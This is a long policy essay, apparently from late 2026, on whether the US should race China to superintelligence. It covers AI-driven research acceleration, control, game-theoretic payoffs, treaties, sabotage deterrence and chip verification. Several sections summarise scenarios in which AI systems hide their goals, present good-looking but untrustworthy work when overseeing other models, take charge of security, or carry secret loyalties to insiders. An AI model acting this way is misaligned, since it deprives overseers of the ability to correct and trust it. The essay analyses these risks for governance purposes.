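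*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A company's lead therefore includes knowledge of how to speed up research, which a spy could steal.

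The researchers themselves must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The reasoning goes as follows:

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
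- Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so getting two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra's estimate is rough, but if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't triple the pace of research on algorithms until January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

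When AI progress speeds up, each month of lead gives a country a larger advantage in capability. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms at 25 times the ordinary rate by August 2027, so two months of its work equal about four years of research without AI help. Aschenbrenner says that even a short lead could then be decisive.

The rival is speeding up too, though, so it needs less time to make the same progress. If it was 24 months behind and doubles its pace, it can reach the leader's present position in 12 months. A six-month pause would then use up half the lead instead of a quarter.

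If AI sped up safety work by the same factor, a three-month pause would allow as much of it as six months would have otherwise, and the leader would lose nothing from the change. That may be possible for experiments, but it is much harder for anything that depends on human judgement. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, does in one day, and no legislature or treaty negotiation will move as fast as AI.

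A government or company may also be late to notice that it is time to pause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Could the winner control it?

According to Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

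In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses most of these forms of control long before anyone notices a disaster. Its engineers make Agent-3 more capable by letting it reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, but they can then no longer follow its reasoning. They correct bad behaviour when they see it, but can't tell whether they have changed the system's goals or only taught it to hide them. Later they put Agent-4, the system they need to contain, in charge of the company's computer security. By 2028 officials still have the formal power to overrule Agent-4's successor, but they hardly ever use it. AI 2027 places the last plausible chance to regain control in December 2027, when the public is very optimistic.

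Aguirre argues that control is adversarial by nature, and that people would lose a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable, whatever restrictions they first placed on it. He compares people controlling a superintelligence to a fern trying to run General Motors. The company might look after the fern very well, but the fern couldn't follow the company's decisions, let alone reverse them. So even if the superintelligence were benevolent, a government that raced to build it in order to hold power might end up with no real control.

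The analogy leaves out that people design AIs and can test them, look inside them and use other AIs to monitor them, while ferns can do none of this with General Motors. The most common hope is that people would align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align the next one, and repeat the process, so that they never have to control a superintelligence directly. Aschenbrenner's plan to move compute to alignment research during a pause depends on something similar.

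In both endings of *AI 2027*, AI models are used to oversee more capable ones. In the race ending, this fails at an early step. Agent-3 is a poor judge of whether Agent-4 is honest because it has learned to produce work that looks good, though it isn't plotting against anyone. In the slowdown ending, researchers first build a system that is still misaligned but whose reasoning they can read. They try different kinds of training, read the results, and find one that gives the next model the right goals. That model then oversees a more capable one whose reasoning people can't read.

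Every later step in the chain depends on the early ones, which are the only ones people can properly check. If each step had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, four steps would all succeed about 81% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, and a failure that someone catches needn't be fatal. Still, developers would need to be patient at the point when a race gives them the least time.

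Much therefore depends on whether the systems that automate AI research still reason in readable words that match what they are really doing. If they do, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be considerably more optimistic. They also admit that researchers have no consensus about what goals early AGI would have. Aguirre's argument is stronger for a vastly superhuman system than for the first few steps towards one, and a careful leader would want to stop during those steps.

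*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises the problem of control without estimating how likely people are to fail. It starts from the belief, held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, a country that lost control of its superintelligence would face an enemy of that strength at home. The paper adds that the advantage would be decisive only if it came very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. But people are least likely to control progress when it is sudden.

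### Would rivals let anyone win?

The same paper turns the case for racing against itself a second time. If governments are rational and understand how decisive superintelligence would be, Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals have good reason to attack an American project before it finishes. This is Aguirre's prediction of sabotage and war in a more careful form, because it specifies when a racing country could avoid that risk:

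- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing either.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible for something that needs so many chips and so much power.
- Its rivals think they can still win.

The third condition is the only realistic one, and it conflicts with the idea of a healthy lead. Rivals who think they can still win have less reason to attack, but they are also close enough to take advantage of any pause. If the leader gets far enough ahead to pause safely and protect itself from its own AI, its rivals lose hope of winning and have the most reason to attack.

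Katzke and Futerman argue that attacking the United States need not be suicidal, because a rival could limit itself to using cyberweapons or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and bet that Washington wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. A government that expected to lose its independence for good might accept that bet. But it would have to believe that the attack would set the Americans back by years rather than weeks, and be very confident in its judgement of an unprecedented technology. Governments often misjudge far simpler things, and their doubts could hold them back as easily as push them into war.

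The Chinese government in *AI 2027* is in almost exactly this position. It considers invading Taiwan, and in the slowdown ending it considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, but it doesn't attack even when it fails to get one. *AI 2027* treats this as plausible, so war is far from certain even on assumptions close to Katzke and Futerman's. But a race makes national security depend on the other side's hesitation, which would be rash.

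None of this applies to a country that wants a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a lead was still the dominant aim in American politics when they wrote, and that the United States can pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

### Who would hold the power?

Even if the winner controlled its AI and nobody attacked, a system that could disarm China would also be the strongest force inside the United States, and somebody would be giving it orders. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain that person. Katzke and Futerman think such concentrated power is probably incompatible with democratic checks and balances. They think a race makes the problem worse, because a project that has to be fast and secret gives the public no say.

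Constitutional checks also rely on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator with superintelligence would no longer need such people, so his trust in institutions is least justified in the situation he is planning for.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several ways to seize power, some of which need no soldiers. An executive could replace subordinates with AI systems that never object. A few insiders could train a system to be secretly loyal to them and have it build the same loyalty into each successor. A president could claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief, then order it to make the next version even more obedient. In the slowdown ending, a few of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AI might betray them. The researchers can also read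 the system's reasoning, which makes it hard to conceal a loyalty to a few insiders.

AI 2027 argues that a power grab is avoidable. If developers can make an AI obey a particular person, they can very likely make it obey the law, and they can test military systems for willingness to help with a coup. In the story, each member of the committee can read every other member's conversations with the AI, and both parties get equal access to it in the 2028 election.

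These are real safeguards, and they answer part of the objection to Aschenbrenner. But they come much more from the AI's design and the committee's rules than from the Constitution. Someone has to write them during the race, and the people best placed to do so are the ones the safeguards would restrain. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its control, and says it could probably keep power indefinitely if it chose to.

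## Whether the race is inevitable, and what China would do

People who call the race inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- Somebody will build AGI.
- Governments will take over its development.
- No agreement to stop or slow down can hold.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Companies could build AGI without any government programme, and governments could take over the work and then agree to halt it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) thinks a deal with China might even require a government takeover of AI development, because a government worried enough to sign one wouldn't leave superintelligence to private firms.

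Aschenbrenner says he is describing rather than prescribing when he discusses government takeover, and his forecast has a date, so events can test it. Aguirre calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". This is a good answer to the claim that somebody will build AGI, because frontier AI needs scarce chips, huge amounts of power and the decisions of a few companies. But governments may find the choice very hard to change if their incentives give each of them good reason to make it whatever the others do.

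### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or stop, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both stop, each gets 3. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets 4. A side that loses the race or loses control of its AI gets 0.

If China stops, the United States gets 3 by stopping too. If it races alone and keeps control with probability p, it gets 4p on average, so racing is better than stopping only if p is above 0.75. With a 50% chance of control, racing alone gets it only 2 on average.

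If China races, the United States gets nothing by stopping, but racing has some value as long as there is any chance of winning and keeping control of the AGI. Winning with control is worth 4, so with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of control, racing is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The United States therefore races, even though each side would get 3 if both stopped.

When p is below 0.75, it is therefore stable for both sides to stop or for both to race, but only the race is stable when p is above 0.75. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint in that case, since two equal racers get at most 2 each, but neither would stick to it.

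In practice, neither government can be certain that the other has stopped. If s is the chance that the other has stopped, stopping is worth 3s. Racing is worth 4ps + 2p(1 − s), assuming each side is equally likely to win if both race. Stopping is better when s is greater than 2p/(3 − 2p).

| Chance that a winner keeps control (p) | How sure a side must be that the other has stopped (s) |
|---|---|
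| 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 88% |
| Above 75% | No level of certainty is enough |

This is why Aguirre's proposal depends on both a shared belief in the danger and verification, meaning technical and legal ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. A government that puts its chance of control at 90% would race even if inspectors proved that its rival had stopped, while one that puts it at 60% would stop, but only with good evidence that its rival had too. Both governments have to believe in the danger, because if China's leaders are confident of control, they will race, and then racing is the best reply even for an American government that expects it to go badly.

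Different payoffs would change the result. If sole dominance were worth 10, racing alone would be better than stopping at any p above 0.3. The example also treats living under a rival's superintelligence as being as bad as losing control to a machine, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view. Suppose instead that living under a rival's superintelligence is worth 1 and sole dominance keeps its original value. Suppose also that a lone racer keeps control half the time, but the winner of a hurried two-sided race does so only one time in ten. Stopping while the other side races is then worth 0.5 and joining the race is worth 0.25, so a country should stop even if its rival won't.

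### Predictions that help to cause a race

The same example illustrates the complaint that predictions of a race can be self-fulfilling. With a 50% chance of control, a government should stop if it is 60% sure that its rival has stopped, but race if it is only 40% sure. An influential essay saying that China will certainly race could therefore move Washington from stopping to racing. Chinese officials would then have good reason to expect the US to race, and to race too.

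Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, appears to have influenced the Biden administration's view of AI. In its account, officials came to see AI as a race to AGI that China must not win, and they restricted China's access to chips to slow it down.

A step that one side considers defensive can look like an attack to the other. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The American players evidently hadn't set out to start a war over Taiwan, though the moderator's ruling is not evidence of what Beijing would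 do.

The prediction may still be true. If China would race regardless of what Americans say, then telling Washington so is simply a warning. Much therefore depends on what China is doing.

### China's position and intentions

Chinese models are months behind American ones. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated a gap of three to six months in May 2025, using public rankings. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, puts the gap at perhaps eight months and says it is unclear whether it will grow or narrow. These rough estimates come from different sources, so they don't establish a trend, but both are far short of the healthy lead Aschenbrenner wanted.

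China is further behind in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's efforts to build its own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the critique of Plan A lists many things that China makes more of than the United States, including electricity, batteries, drones and industrial robots. Those would matter a great deal if superintelligence needed factories to turn its designs into weapons.

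China's stated policy is not to race to AGI. Chan (2026), a specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. Their programmes include a national plan from 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus". Spending figures wouldn't settle whether China is also pursuing AGI, because the same chips and data centres can serve factories or train a general model.

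If Chan is right, China has not yet joined the race that Aschenbrenner describes. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he was arguing about what China could do once its government took AGI seriously. But it means American policy could still influence whether the Chinese government does so.

The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said there had been few orders. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Smuggling weakens Amodei's plan to hold China back and would also make it harder to count China's chips under a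 treaty.

### What the two governments have agreed

China announced an AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September both governments announced a dialogue, along with a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify. The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are specifically about superhuman AI.

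When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Before the summit, he had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

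These measures could prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but none of those reported so far limits how capable an AI either country may build. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent still argued that American labs had to keep their lead. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. This would give both governments the option of a stronger deal without committing them to one.

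### Political will in Washington

Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI programme, The Project, but nothing like it was publicly under way in December 2026. The leading labs have remained private companies, and in 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* was still discussing what the country should do "whether or not we launch a national project". Aschenbrenner's forecast was for 2027 or 2028, so it could still come true.

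So far the White House has preferred to have the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 six of them signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Reuters reported that the White House later gave them until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House was also considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But the Accord does not require any company to slow down. Around the time he announced it, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

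The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by December. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

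The administration and the companies are evidently willing to accept some oversight, as long as they don't lose the lead. The bill brings something close to Aguirre's position into Congress, but passing a bill takes far more support than introducing one. An American ban also wouldn't bind China, though Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks it could still help. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the United States should regulate itself first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American work would slow China's too.

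### A verified slowdown

In the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, the course it recommends, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027* who also contributed to the new scenario, describes the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and put billions of such AIs to work on alignment and other problems.

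Aguirre wants nobody to build AGI for now, whereas Plan A depends on building it in enormous numbers and confining it to heavily guarded data centres. His caps on compute would stay until an international agreement lifted them, while Plan A's ceiling is meant to rise. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's demand for strong guarantees.

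Plan A moves quickly because agreements don't last. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This is also a problem for Aguirre, whose plan needs governments to keep renewing their restraint, with no planned end.

The forecasters think China would agree partly because it shares American fears and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a rising and confident country would accept such an invasive agreement because it is eight months behind. Kokotajlo concedes in reply that the argument is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't see the gap as dangerous. He adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. He is right, but an agreement needs both governments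 to want one at the same time.

The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until China agrees to a joint ban. Another objection is that inspection would give governments physical access to almost all AI activity when the economy depends on AI for almost everything. Kokotajlo replies to both objections that the alternatives are worse, and that the plan could protect more private use than it does now. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

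### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain a race without a treaty. If a state tries to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the major powers' situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

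The threat of sabotage is attractive because it can restrain leaders who don't believe that superintelligence is dangerous, which neither inspections nor Aguirre's warnings could do. Under the invented payoffs, if sabotage succeeds with probability d and leaves the racer with 0, racing alone is worth 4p(1 − d). Even a government certain of controlling its AI should then stop if d is above 25%.

Aguirre also expects rivals to sabotage a leading project, but he thinks this would escalate to war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would make it unnecessary. For that to work, each side has to know when the other has crossed the threshold for sabotage. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no comparable signal for an intelligence explosion, and experts might disagree about whether one had begun. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and watching rival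 projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no tidy technical solution.

Plan A makes a similar threat part of its agreement, with each country able to destroy the other's new data centres. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that this could encourage a country to strike first, or to destroy data centres quickly during a false alarm. Unlike some nuclear forces, a data centre built to be vulnerable can't survive an attack and retaliate, so its owner has reason to act before losing it. That seems a serious flaw in both proposals, though better information about what each side is doing would reduce it.

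### Whether inspectors could catch a breakout

To answer Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout, inspectors would need to check what known data centres are doing and whether there are any hidden ones.

Some verification could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The host country would have to let them in. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. It would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox give an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

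A hidden data centre may be hard to find, so tracking chips from the few factories that can produce them makes more sense. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the size and power consumption of large data centres. It calculates that a country with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

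That figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A project that would take two months on all of a country's AI chips would take about 11 years on 1.5% of them. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, the project would take only about two and a half years. That is still much slower than the sprint Aschenbrenner fears. Plan A makes the problem worse by having companies publish their research, because a hidden project could use every new discovery.

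A country could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting to race again. The other side would know at once and could do the same, so the first country wouldn't gain much of a lead. But both would have far more chips than before the agreement, so the new race would be faster. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

Tracking chips would therefore deal with most of the breakout objection for as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre. Tracking would stop working once a few scattered academic supercomputers were enough. The monitoring equipment also has to be ready before AI research is fully automated, for which Kokotajlo's median estimate is the end of 2028. If engineers began work on the equipment in December 2026, they would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and the two governments would still need an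 agreement to use it.
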